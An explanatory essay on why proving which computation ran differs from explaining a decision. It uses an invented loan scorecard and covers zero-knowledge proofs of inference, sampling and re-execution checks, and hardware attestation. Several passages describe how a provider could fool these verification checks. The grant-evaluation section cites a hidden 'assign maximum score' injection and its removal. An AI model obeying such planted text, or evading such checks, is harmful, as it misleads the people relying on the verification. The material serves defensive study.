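# Why proving which computation ran differs from explaining a decision

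## One refused loan and four questions about it

A credit score is a number that a lender or credit bureau computes from someone's financial record to predict whether that person will repay. Software computes the score, and the lender's decision often follows from it with little human thought. When the lender refuses a loan, several people, such as the applicant, an auditor or a court, may want evidence of different things. Cryptographers can prove that a particular program produced a particular result, and some chips sign statements about the software they have loaded. Lawyers ask lenders for reasons. All of this tends to be called transparency, although a lender can do very well at one part of it and fail at another.

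An invented lender makes the parts easier to tell apart. It scores applicants with this formula:

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands of euros − 30) − 200 × (debt-to-income ratio − 0.30) − 40 if the applicant missed a payment in the last 24 months

One applicant earns 28,000 euros, has a debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debts) of 0.42 and has one missed payment on record. The applicant starts with 600 points and loses 4 for income, 24 for the ratio and 40 for the missed payment, which leaves a score of 532. The lender approves only scores of 570 or more, so it refuses the loan.

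Real scorecards are longer but similar. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that holds a file on nearly every adult in the country, awards points on twelve criteria to produce its new score, which ranges from 100 to 999. PwC Legal, a law firm, reports that a person with no payment disruption on record gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who had one and settled it gets 100 at first and 135 later. Banks use simple statistical models too. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which tests a cryptographic method on American mortgage records, uses a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a fixed curve converts into a probability) with four inputs, including income and the debt-to-income ratio. It describes this type of model as "present at essentially every bank".

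### What it takes to read a model

The lender's formula is a model, a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each fact counts, here 2, −200 and −40. A credit committee could have picked them by hand, or they could have come from training, in which a program searches past cases for the weights that would have predicted best. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. The program receives the records of earlier borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and picks from a given family of rules the one with the smallest average error on those records. Using the finished model on a new case, as in working out the 532, is called inference.

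A trained model can still be easy to read. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trained a scorecard on a public dataset of borrowers. The scorecard has five predictors with whole-number weights, so anyone can check a score on paper. For example, having eight or more open credit lines and loans adds one point, and a total of 10 or more marks the borrower as high-risk.

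A scorecard is readable because each weight belongs to one named characteristic and the effects add up. The applicant can see that without the missed payment the score would be 572, enough for the loan. With the missed payment still on file, the ratio would have to fall to 0.23 for approval, or the income rise to 47,000 euros at the same ratio. Even here, the ratio lowers the score by 24 points only when compared with a ratio of 0.30; compared with 0.36, it lowers the score by 12. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about refusals in general, that naming an unfavourable characteristic explains little until one knows how the model uses it and what the comparison is.

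A neural network has no such layout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of connected nodes. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The applicant's income would enter at the first layer, and the next layer would already mix it with the ratio and the payment record. After that, no single number in the model is the weight of income. Larger networks are even harder to understand. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, lists several models with one to four billion parameters (the weights plus a few other learned values) as examples of *small* language models. Someone reading one weight per second would need almost 32 years to read a billion, and would still understand very little. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*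 (2026), networks spread what they have learned across many nodes, and an individual node often responds to several unrelated things. A network for credit scoring could be far smaller than a language model, but the mixing would still begin at the first layer.

### Four questions

Four questions about the refusal sound alike and need different evidence:

- Did this scorecard run on this file? This is a question of computational integrity, the property that a stated output really came from running a stated program on stated inputs.
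- Where did the scorecard and the data come from? The answer is their provenance, the documented origin and history of a model, a dataset or an output.
- Did the lender judge everyone by the same rule? This belongs to procedural accountability, which means being answerable for how one makes decisions: by a rule fixed in advance, applied to all and open to review.
- Why did the lender refuse this person? A substantive explanation answers that in a way the person can understand and contest.

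Auditors are the most likely to ask about computational integrity. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a financial institution that has to prove to an auditing company that its credit risk scores come from the declared, approved model, and wants to do so without revealing the model. Applicants also have reason to ask. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA reports that around 25 percent of firms have moved from its older industry scores to the new one, and expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026. A person who adds up the new score's twelve criteria at home may therefore be checking a score that the lender never saw. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) observed that no amount of disclosure removes this doubt, because people can still wonder whether the disclosed rule was used in their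 own case.

An auditor who is allowed to see everything can easily get the evidence by running the formula again and comparing the results. But the lender may want to keep its weights secret, and the applicant's file is private. Three cryptographic tools deal with this problem.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing the −40 in the scorecard to −41 produces an entirely different hash. If the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

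A commitment is a short published string that binds its author to hidden data, such as model weights, without revealing the data. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope, which the author can open later to show that nothing inside has changed. If the lender published a plain hash of its simple scorecard, a rival could hash likely formulas until one matched, so the lender mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

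A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the decision-maker commits to the rule, the input and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the input gives the outcome, without revealing any of the three. Such proofs take a lot of computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) puts their cost for the largest AI models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable, though researchers have demonstrated them on small models.

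Suppose the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. The lender's proof is still valid, because the scorecard did run on this file and did produce 532. On the correct file, the applicant would have scored 572 and got the loan, so computational integrity holds but the provenance of the data has failed. Abak (2026) plainly acknowledges this limit in *AIREP*, a proposed format for signed records of individual AI decisions: anyone with a valid key can sign a false report, and the signature will check out. The auditor in *Show Me You Comply* likewise has to find out separately where the approved inputs came from, and whether the statement the lender proved is the one the regulator cares about.

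Provenance is the concern of anyone who finds an unfamiliar entry in a file, and also of the bank's own staff when they want to know whose repayment histories went into the training. Cryptography can protect the records that answer them, but somebody has to have kept those records: which creditor reported the missed payment and on what date, which dataset the lender trained on, who approved the weights. Getting hold of them can be hard. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes a person who disputed how long SCHUFA had them living at their address. SCHUFA offered a correction only against an official certificate that costs money, and did not tell the person where the data came from. (The report draws on especially striking complaints from March to May 2026, which cannot show how common such cases are.)

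Good provenance records don't prove which computation ran, either. The invented lender could trace every entry in the file to its source and produce the minutes in which its credit committee approved the scorecard, while its server still ran last year's version, which deducts 60 points for a missed payment. The letter would then report a score of 512, but the approved scorecard gives 532.

A refused applicant may wonder whether everyone faced the same rule but can hardly find out alone, because the answer lies in other people's files. Consumer groups and anti-discrimination bodies ask on behalf of many applicants at once. They mainly want procedural regularity, which means that the lender fixed one rule beforehand and applied it consistently in every case. The lender could provide good evidence of this by publishing a commitment to the rule before applications arrive, then giving a proof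 for each decision that refers back to that commitment. Procedural regularity is narrower than accountability, which also requires a person or body with the power to see the committed rule and object to it.

A lender could do all of that, and so treat every applicant alike, but still send a letter that reads "532, refused" without explaining the decision. In one of the complaints that vzbv collected, a person who disagreed with a rating asked SCHUFA to clarify and review it. By that person's account, SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and could not change. SCHUFA may well have been right that the score was computed correctly, but that reply didn't explain the rating.

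A substantive explanation is mainly for the refused applicant, and perhaps also for a debt adviser or a judge. Data protection and credit law each give the applicant some claim to one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives such explanations three aims: to help the person understand the decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result. A complete record of the computation meets none of these very well. Kirat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account. A trace lists every step, and usually only programmers can follow it. A logical account explains why each step led to the next. An argued explanation gives the data and the procedure that together produced the result. They compare this to an election, where the outcome depends on both the ballots and the method of counting them. An argued explanation of the refused loan fits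 in two sentences. The file shows a missed payment, and the rule deducts 40 points for that. Without the deduction the score would be 572, above the 570 that the lender requires.

A bank can give an explanation this good and still show favouritism. Kirat and colleagues point out that in many banks the score is only a recommendation and an employee makes the final decision. If the branch manager ignores missed payments for acquaintances, our applicant can receive a full and accurate account of the refusal while a neighbour who has an identical file but knows the manager gets the loan.

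### Explaining a decision and justifying it

"What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one of the people in the German complaints, on learning that housing affects the score. A table of points would show exactly how much housing matters, but it wouldn't answer the question. The person wants a justification, which gives reasons why a decision rule is lawful or fair rather than describing how it works. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction. A justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

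The invented lender gives an explanation when it says, "You lost 40 points for the missed payment." To justify the deduction, it would have to show, for instance, that people who missed a payment in the last two years default more often, that the law allows it to use such records, and that 40 points is a reasonable penalty. All four questions could have satisfactory answers without settling whether the deduction is justified. Kroll and colleagues concede that their own proposal can guarantee consistent standards but not good ones.

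Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies justification to the model as a whole, based on its track record and its fairness across everyone it might be used on, and leaves individual decisions to be contested on other grounds. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), Górski wants a justification for each decision. Górski argues that formulas and weights are useless to a loan applicant, even when experts can read the model, and that the bank should set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them.

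Górski is probably right about what most applicants can use, but acknowledges a problem with the comparison to judges, whose written reasons may differ from what led them to decide. A lender could take advantage of such a difference by telling the applicant that an income of 28,000 euros is too low for a loan of this size, which sounds reasonable and may be lawful. But income accounted for just 4 of the 68 points this applicant lost. An applicant who believed the letter and found a job paying 30,000 euros would still have the same debt ratio, score 536, and be refused again.

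## Proving that a committed model produced an output

The invented lender can prove that its scorecard gave this applicant 532 points without showing anyone the scorecard. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof of inference. The method is much the same for a large language model, though it takes far more computation, and the lender's formula is small enough to follow by hand.

It helps to tidy the formula first. With income in thousands of euros and the debt ratio as a percentage, it shortens to

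score = 600 + 2 × income − 2 × ratio − 40 × missed

where "missed" is 1 for someone who missed a payment in the last 24 months and 0 for everyone else. The applicant's file is then 28, 42 and 1, which gives 600 + 56 − 84 − 40 = 532, as before.

### The statement

Write w for the weights (600, 2, −2, −40), x for the file (28, 42, 1) and y for the output, 532. Com is the procedure that makes a commitment, c is the string that the lender published, and f_w is the model with the weights w filled in. The lender, as prover, shows that the following is true:

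The prover knows weights w such that Com(w) = c and f_w(x) = y.

The auditor sees c, x, y and the general form of f, here a weighted sum. Only the lender has w. (Com also takes the secret random value that stops rivals from guessing the scorecard, but the notation omits it.) *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a proof system for language models, also lets the prover hide x behind a separate commitment. This would suit an applicant who doesn't want auditors to read their file.

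A proof system for this statement needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. In symbols, if y* differs from f_w(x), then for any forged proof π*

Pr[Verify(π*, x, y*, c) = accept] ≤ negl(λ)

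where λ is a security setting and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. Wang calculates a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

The word "knows" in the statement also matters, because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would show very little. Since c is so short, other weights that lead to the same c almost certainly exist, though nobody can find them, and some of those would give this applicant 540 points. Cryptographers therefore ask for knowledge soundness, which means that an extraction procedure could in principle recover the weights from any prover who succeeds.

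In a zero-knowledge proof, a program without the weights, called a simulator, could imitate everything the verifier sees so well that no feasible test could tell the difference. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the weights from the proof. The guarantee doesn't cover the output itself. Anyone who collects the files and scores of four sufficiently different applicants has four equations for the lender's four weights and can solve for them.

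### From the scorecard to the proof

Before any application arrives, the lender commits to the weights, usually using a Merkle tree if the model is large. The lender hashes each piece of the weights, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The lender publishes the root and can later show that a particular piece belongs to it without revealing the others.

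The lender then writes the model as arithmetic constraints, equations that hold only if the computation is right. For the scorecard they are:

- a = w₁ × income
- b = w₂ × ratio
- d = w₃ × missed
- score = w₀ + a + b + d
- missed × (missed − 1) = 0

The last equation forces "missed" to be 0 or 1. The refusal needs a comparison, which addition and multiplication cannot express directly. A score is below 570 if 569 minus the score is zero or more. To prove this for a score of 532, the lender supplies the binary digits of 569 − 532 = 37, which are 100101. More constraints check that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent 37. Proofs about neural networks need the same kind of trick for the curved functions between layers. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains that provers typically add helper values and show that they appear in a public table of correct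 answers.

All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, and a careless design lets a cheat exploit that. If the prime were 101, scores of 532 and 633 would both leave the remainder 27, and a lender could pass one off as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), another proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Even that leaves little room, because a single weighted sum inside such a model can reach 500 million, so Solberg proves for every constraint that the numbers stay too small to wrap around.

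Next the lender runs the model on the file and keeps every intermediate result: 56, −84, −40, 532 and the binary digits. These results and the weights form the witness, the private evidence that the statement is true. Solberg counts about 600 billion values in the witness for a language model with 32 billion parameters run on a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is too many to fit in the computer's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time.

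Many systems now produce the proof itself with the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a long sum with a few checks at random points. Put the four weights at the corners of a square: 600 at (0,0), 2 at (0,1), −2 at (1,0) and −40 at (1,1). Let W(s,t) be the function that takes these values at the corners and changes at a steady rate along each side. Let X(s,t) do the same for 1, 28, 42 and 1, where the leading 1 goes with the constant 600. The score is W × X added up over the four corners. The lender starts by adding over t only, which leaves a formula in s:

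q(s) = 656 + 22,768s − 23,548s²

The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 656 − 124 = 532, then picks a random number, say s = 3. The lender has to defend the value q(3) = −142,972 in the same way, with a second formula in t. The auditor picks another random number, say t = 5, and only one fact about the weights remains to check. The lender opens the commitment to show that W(3,5) = 4,204, and the auditor works out X(3,5) = −761 from the file. Their product, −3,199,244, has to equal the value of the lender's second formula at t = 5.

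To claim a false score of 540, the lender would need a different q, one for which q(0) + q(1) = 540. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two values of s, so at a randomly chosen s the lender's q almost certainly gives a wrong value. The same thing happens in the next round, and at the end the commitment fixes the true value of W, so the lender can't change W to match its claim. Solberg draws the random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the lender's chance of going undetected is negligible.

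This is a lot of work for four multiplications, but each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion multiplications take only 30 rounds. The auditor doesn't have to be present, because the prover can take the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which it can influence only by starting over. The whole exchange then becomes one file that anyone can check later.

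The opened value, 4,204, reveals one equation about the secret weights, and a few more such values would reveal all the weights. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks to prevent this. Solberg's system is not yet zero-knowledge and would leak a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers around the system.

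### A valid proof on the wrong file

The statement being proved does not identify the applicant. The scorecard turns (28, 42, 1) into 532 and (28, 42, 0) into 572, and the lender could produce a valid proof of either. So if the missed payment belongs to someone else, the proof of the wrong score still passes every check, because the constraint on "missed" requires only that it be 0 or 1.

The proof still helps this applicant by committing the lender to the file it used, so the lender can't claim later that the missed payment played no part in the calculation. Once the applicant shows that the payment belongs to someone else, anyone can see that the 532 was calculated from a false entry. But the applicant has to find the error by other means.

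The statement doesn't require a sound rule any more than it requires true inputs. A lender could deduct 400 points for a missed payment, or base the score on the applicant's postcode, and prove the result just as easily. Wang explicitly excludes attacks that corrupt a model through its training data, and doesn't verify training at all. The statement also doesn't require a lawful purpose. If the lender secretly scored people for a landlord who had no right to see their credit files, the equations would be the same.

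The statement also gives no reason for the result. An applicant who receives the proof learns that some hidden rule turned the file into 532, but because the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing more about the rule. A lender could prove further statements about the hidden weights, including some that would be part of an explanation, but it would have to choose and prove them separately.

Even the size of a model can be misleading. A lender could advertise a scorecard with twelve criteria but set nine of the weights to zero, and every proof would be valid without revealing the zeros. Similarly, a company that sells access to a language model could commit to a model of the advertised size in which many weights add nothing to the output. The customer would have good evidence that the answers came from the committed weights, but no evidence that producing them took as much useful computation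 as the customer paid for.

### What the proofs cost

Proving the scorecard's output involves only a handful of multiplications and one comparison, so computing power is hardly an obstacle for lenders that use such models. It matters if the lender has a language model read applicants' bank statements. Most research now focuses on models of this kind, whose outputs do need checking. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that offered the same open model, Kimi K2. By a rough measure of how the model called other software, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version.

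In January 2023, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) tested six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, in *The Cost of Intelligence*. A year later, zkLLM (2024) could prove the computations of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for a model of that size, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output. If every token of a 2,000-token answer needed its own pass, the proofs alone would take more than 18 days.

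Proving was also slow for smaller models. Sanjaya and colleagues ran a later system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while running the model took 94.55 milliseconds, so proving took about 1,560 times as long. Their own method splits the proof into parts that the cores can work on in parallel, which makes proving up to 6.84 times faster.

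FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic partners released on 2 November 2026, works at a much larger scale than earlier systems. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prover processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

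Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as ordinary prefill, in which a model reads a whole text at once, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. That is far below the ratio for GPT-2, though the two comparisons use different machines and baselines. But Solberg, who built a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check how the provider picked at random among likely tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete.

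Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. On one GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But the system doesn't hide the weights, and its proofs are several times larger than FlashProve's.

In September 2026, less than eight weeks before FlashProve's release, *Beyond Training* had rated proofs of inference as "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away. None of the four large vendors in its survey offered them, and it judged their cost prohibitive for frontier models, the most capable ones. FlashProve has made part of that assessment out of date, since it works on a large model, with 400 billion parameters. The judgment about cost still looks right for high-volume services, because a provider that proved every reply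 would need many times its present hardware. Anthropic itself speaks of "intermediate progress", a phrase Constantin (2026) includes in the news summary of *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Pogorelec reports that the developers also warn that their paper, the machine-checked version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is a lot for one chatbot answer but almost nothing compared with the other costs of deciding on a loan, so a lender could afford to prove every refusal long before a chatbot company could prove every reply.

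### Whole numbers and the model in service

A valid proof may still describe a slightly different model from the one that made the decision, because the constraints work with whole numbers while language models normally use floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

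In a language model, the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change which token the model chooses, and everything after that token may change too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that outputs vary even when the user sets the model to always choose the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt under that setting produced 80 different outputs.

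Provers deal with this by replacing the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same result for the same input. For the scorecard, the replacement can change decisions near the threshold. Suppose the lender's server uses exact incomes while the version in the proof rounds them to the nearest thousand euros. An applicant with an income of 26,600 euros, a debt ratio of 42 percent and no missed payment gets 569.2 points from the server, which refuses the loan. The version in the proof rounds the income to 27,000 euros, gives 570 points and approves the loan, so the lender could not prove the refusal it sent.

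Here the lender could count income in single euros. Language models round at billions of steps, which makes the gap harder to close. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same top token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. Solberg also reports that on FlashProve's two test texts, the top token differed at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Many of these differences may be harmless. On two newer models, Solberg's whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A customer may well accept that loss of quality, but the proof applies to the customer's answer only if the provider serves the whole-number version.

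### Checking samples of the real computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) tries to prove things about the model in service. Song is an independent researcher, and the paper's name doesn't mean that FlashProve's developers are behind it. Song argues that with a whole-number substitute for that model, even an honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. These failures also leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on hidden numbers inside the model.

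In Song's design, the provider commits to the weights it uses, their number format, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. The model then runs as usual while a small program records the numbers that pass between its parts. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects random pieces of the computation to check. For each piece, the prover recomputes the result from the recorded inputs inside the proof and shows that the recorded result is within the range allowed by normal rounding. Because each check starts from recorded numbers, small errors can't build up across the model.

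Sampling can miss errors, so Song sets two thresholds, both 0.5 by default. One limits the share of the computation that may be wrong, weighted by the compute each part takes, and the other limits the share of tokens that may break the sampling rule. A provider that fakes half of the computation escapes one random check with probability 1/2 and 105 checks with probability 1/2¹⁰⁵. The probability must be this low because a dishonest provider could retry in secret until it drew a set of checks that missed the faked parts, and the design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

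There is no guarantee of catching cheating below the thresholds. Song says a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The defence of such high limits is that a provider that sends requests to a cheaper model gets practically every piece of the computation wrong, while one that mixes in fewer fakes has to keep both models running and saves less. Lowering both limits to 0.1 would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6.

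This defence works for a customer who suspects the provider of saving money, but it is much weaker for someone whose loan depends on the answer. If a language model writes the decision, changing "approved" to "refused" alters perhaps one token out of hundreds, which is far below the threshold. Song says the system doesn't protect against small tampering of this kind. A proof of the whole computation, such as Solberg's, would catch the changed token.

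The system has other explicit non-goals. It doesn't check whether outside tools gave the model true information. It doesn't stop a model from cutting its own reasoning short under the committed instructions, so a customer who pays for long deliberation may get less of it. It also doesn't cover some elaborate tricks aimed at the checks themselves. In one, the provider sets the model's internal record of the earlier text to zero from some layer onward, which Song estimates could save about 70 percent of the work of reading the text.

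FlashProve-Next is also less developed than its aim suggests. A full response proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has yet to show that the faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge. In almost four million checks across five models, the rounding limits never rejected an honest result. This supports the claim that honest providers would pass, but it can't show how well the system would catch a provider who deliberately tried to cheat.

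### Running the model again

Without a full proof, a customer could rely on signed statements from secure chips, which means trusting the chip's maker. Or somebody could run the model again and compare. Karvonen and colleagues designed a comparison that tolerates rounding noise. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, and the noise comes from a seed, a starting number that lets anyone reproduce it. Provider and verifier agree on the seed in advance. The verifier then feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and computes, for each token,

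δ = (highest noisy score) − (noisy score of the provider's token)

If the provider and verifier select the same token, δ is zero, which happens for more than 98 percent of tokens when the provider is honest. Rounding noise produces a few small gaps, while a different model or different settings produce more and larger ones. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and flags the output if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs.

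In the tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had stored the weights as 4-bit numbers to save memory. A random batch from a cheating provider looked more suspicious than a random honest batch over 99.9 percent of the time. Subtler changes were harder to detect. For one model, a slight increase in the randomness of its choices was hard to distinguish from the normal variation among honest providers using different types of GPU.

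The check requires no extra work from the provider, but the verifier must have the weights, the full prompt and the seed. This works for open models, and for an auditor whom the lender trusts with its model. Song objects that customers of closed models never have any of these, and neither does a refused applicant. The method also evaluates batches, because a single token carries too little information, so its results describe how a provider generally behaves and would be weak evidence about a one-word loan refusal.

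In a variant, the provider also sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. Two tokens are then enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could write any text, run the real model over it to get the right fingerprints, and pass with a perfect score.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check that a committed model produced an output without giving the verifier the whole model. The provider commits to the weights and to every internal value from the run. The verifier picks a random node in the last layer, recomputes its value from the nodes that feed into it, moves to one of those nodes at random, and repeats the process back to the input. The verifier follows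 a path instead of checking scattered nodes because the experiments showed that differences between models mostly appear in the late layers, so many scattered checks would miss them.

Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the formal guarantee covers only cases where a provider swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways to forge a record with a false output. None got past the check, but they haven't proved that every forgery would fail. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the provider has to reveal the weights along each path. Those weights are a tiny fraction of a large network, but in the invented scorecard a single path would reveal all four weights, because each one feeds directly into the score.

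## Hardware attestation and records of origin

A lender that finds cryptographic proofs too slow can use hardware attestation instead. An attestation is a signed statement, usually from a secure chip, about which software a machine has loaded and run. The model keeps its ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the lender doesn't need a whole-number substitute. The model runs somewhat slower, depending on the workload, but nobody has to construct a proof. But anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip and several organisations behind it.

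### From start-up to signature

Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and seals off so that even the operating system can't read or change what is inside. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies this protection to relay services for language models, points out that isolation alone doesn't tell an outsider which program is in there. Remote attestation fills that gap. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. At the invented lender it could work like this:

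1. The chip maker puts a private signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the lender starts its scoring server, each layer of software hashes the next before launching it. Permanent code in the machine hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and so on up to the scoring program and its scorecard. These hashes are the measurements.
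3. The auditor sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce.
5. A verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, the published hashes of the approved software.

If the server had loaded last year's scorecard, its hash would not match the reference value. The nonce stops the lender from sending a good statement saved last month. But the machine's state can change as soon as the chip has signed, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. The measurements also cover only what the software hashes. If the approved program fetched its weights from a database after starting, and nothing hashed them, the lender could change a weight from −40 to −60 without changing the measurements.

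So far the chip has signed nothing about the applicant's score of 532. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records for language-model services, also states that attestation identifies the software environment but connects it to a particular answer only if the application adds a link. That link is usually a second key, which the scoring program generates inside the sealed region. The chip includes the public half in its signed statement, and the program then signs each score with the private half.

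### Whom the auditor has to trust

The auditor trusts the chip maker to keep its certification keys safe and to certify only genuine chips. The firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, must isolate and measure programs correctly. The verifier must compare hashes honestly, and whoever keeps the reference list must put the right hashes on it. Even a correct hash only identifies a program, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes attestation as proving "code identity, not benignity". The hash is useful evidence of good software only if somebody has audited the source code and others can build the program from that code and get the same hash.

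One company may fill most of these roles. NVIDIA vouches for its networking devices and supplies their reference values, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. For its GPUs, NVIDIA runs the verification service, the reference list and the service that reports whether certificates are still valid. Intel describes a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU that uses two independent verifiers, one from each company. NVIDIA still compares the GPU's measurements with its own list, so an auditor who distrusts NVIDIA gains little from Intel's verifier.

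A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs none of this trust in hardware. Whoever owns the computer, a cheating prover would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. The signature on an attestation rests on similar mathematics, but it shows only that a certain key signed a certain measurement. The measurement's accuracy depends on the hardware having worked as its maker intended. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers have broken such guarantees in both Intel's and AMD's secure environments.

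### An attested grant evaluation

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) describes how attestation could help people who apply to a public agency for research money. In this proposal, a language model scores each application against a rubric, a set of criteria with scoring instructions, and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency keeps the model and the rubric secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but applicants still want evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared.

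When an application arrives, the agency hashes the original file. Its software then removes hidden content, because an applicant could write "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. The software also records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned text. All of this happens outside the secure environment.

Inside, the chip measures the software, the model's weights, the rubric and the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each application. An independent verifier compares the result with a reference manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and published when it adopted the policy. The model then receives its instructions, the rubric and the cleaned application. It produces a score for each criterion, written justifications, an estimate of its uncertainty and a list of weaknesses. The environment hashes the complete input and the output. It combines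 the four hashes, the measurement, the attestation, a timestamp from an outside authority and the output itself in one signed bundle. The bundle goes into a log where later deletions would be detectable.

An unsuccessful applicant who obtained the bundle could check it at home. Hashing their own copy of the application should produce the first hash, which shows that the agency registered the right file. Hashing the scores and comments should produce the output hash, which shows that nobody changed them after the model wrote them. The signatures should lead back to the chip maker, the measurement should match the manifest, and the timestamp should be earlier than the complaint.

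The other two hashes are harder to check. The applicant would need the agency's cleaning software to recompute the hash of the cleaned text, and can't recompute the hash of the complete input because that input contains the secret rubric. An auditor with access to the software and the rubric could check both hashes for the applicant.

The model reads the cleaned text, so Bicakci's claim that attestation certifies that the model "processed the unmodified input" is slightly overstated. The cleaning rule keeps only readable text and the section structure. Taken literally, it drops every figure, so an application whose main evidence is a graph could lose the graph and still pass every check the applicant can run.

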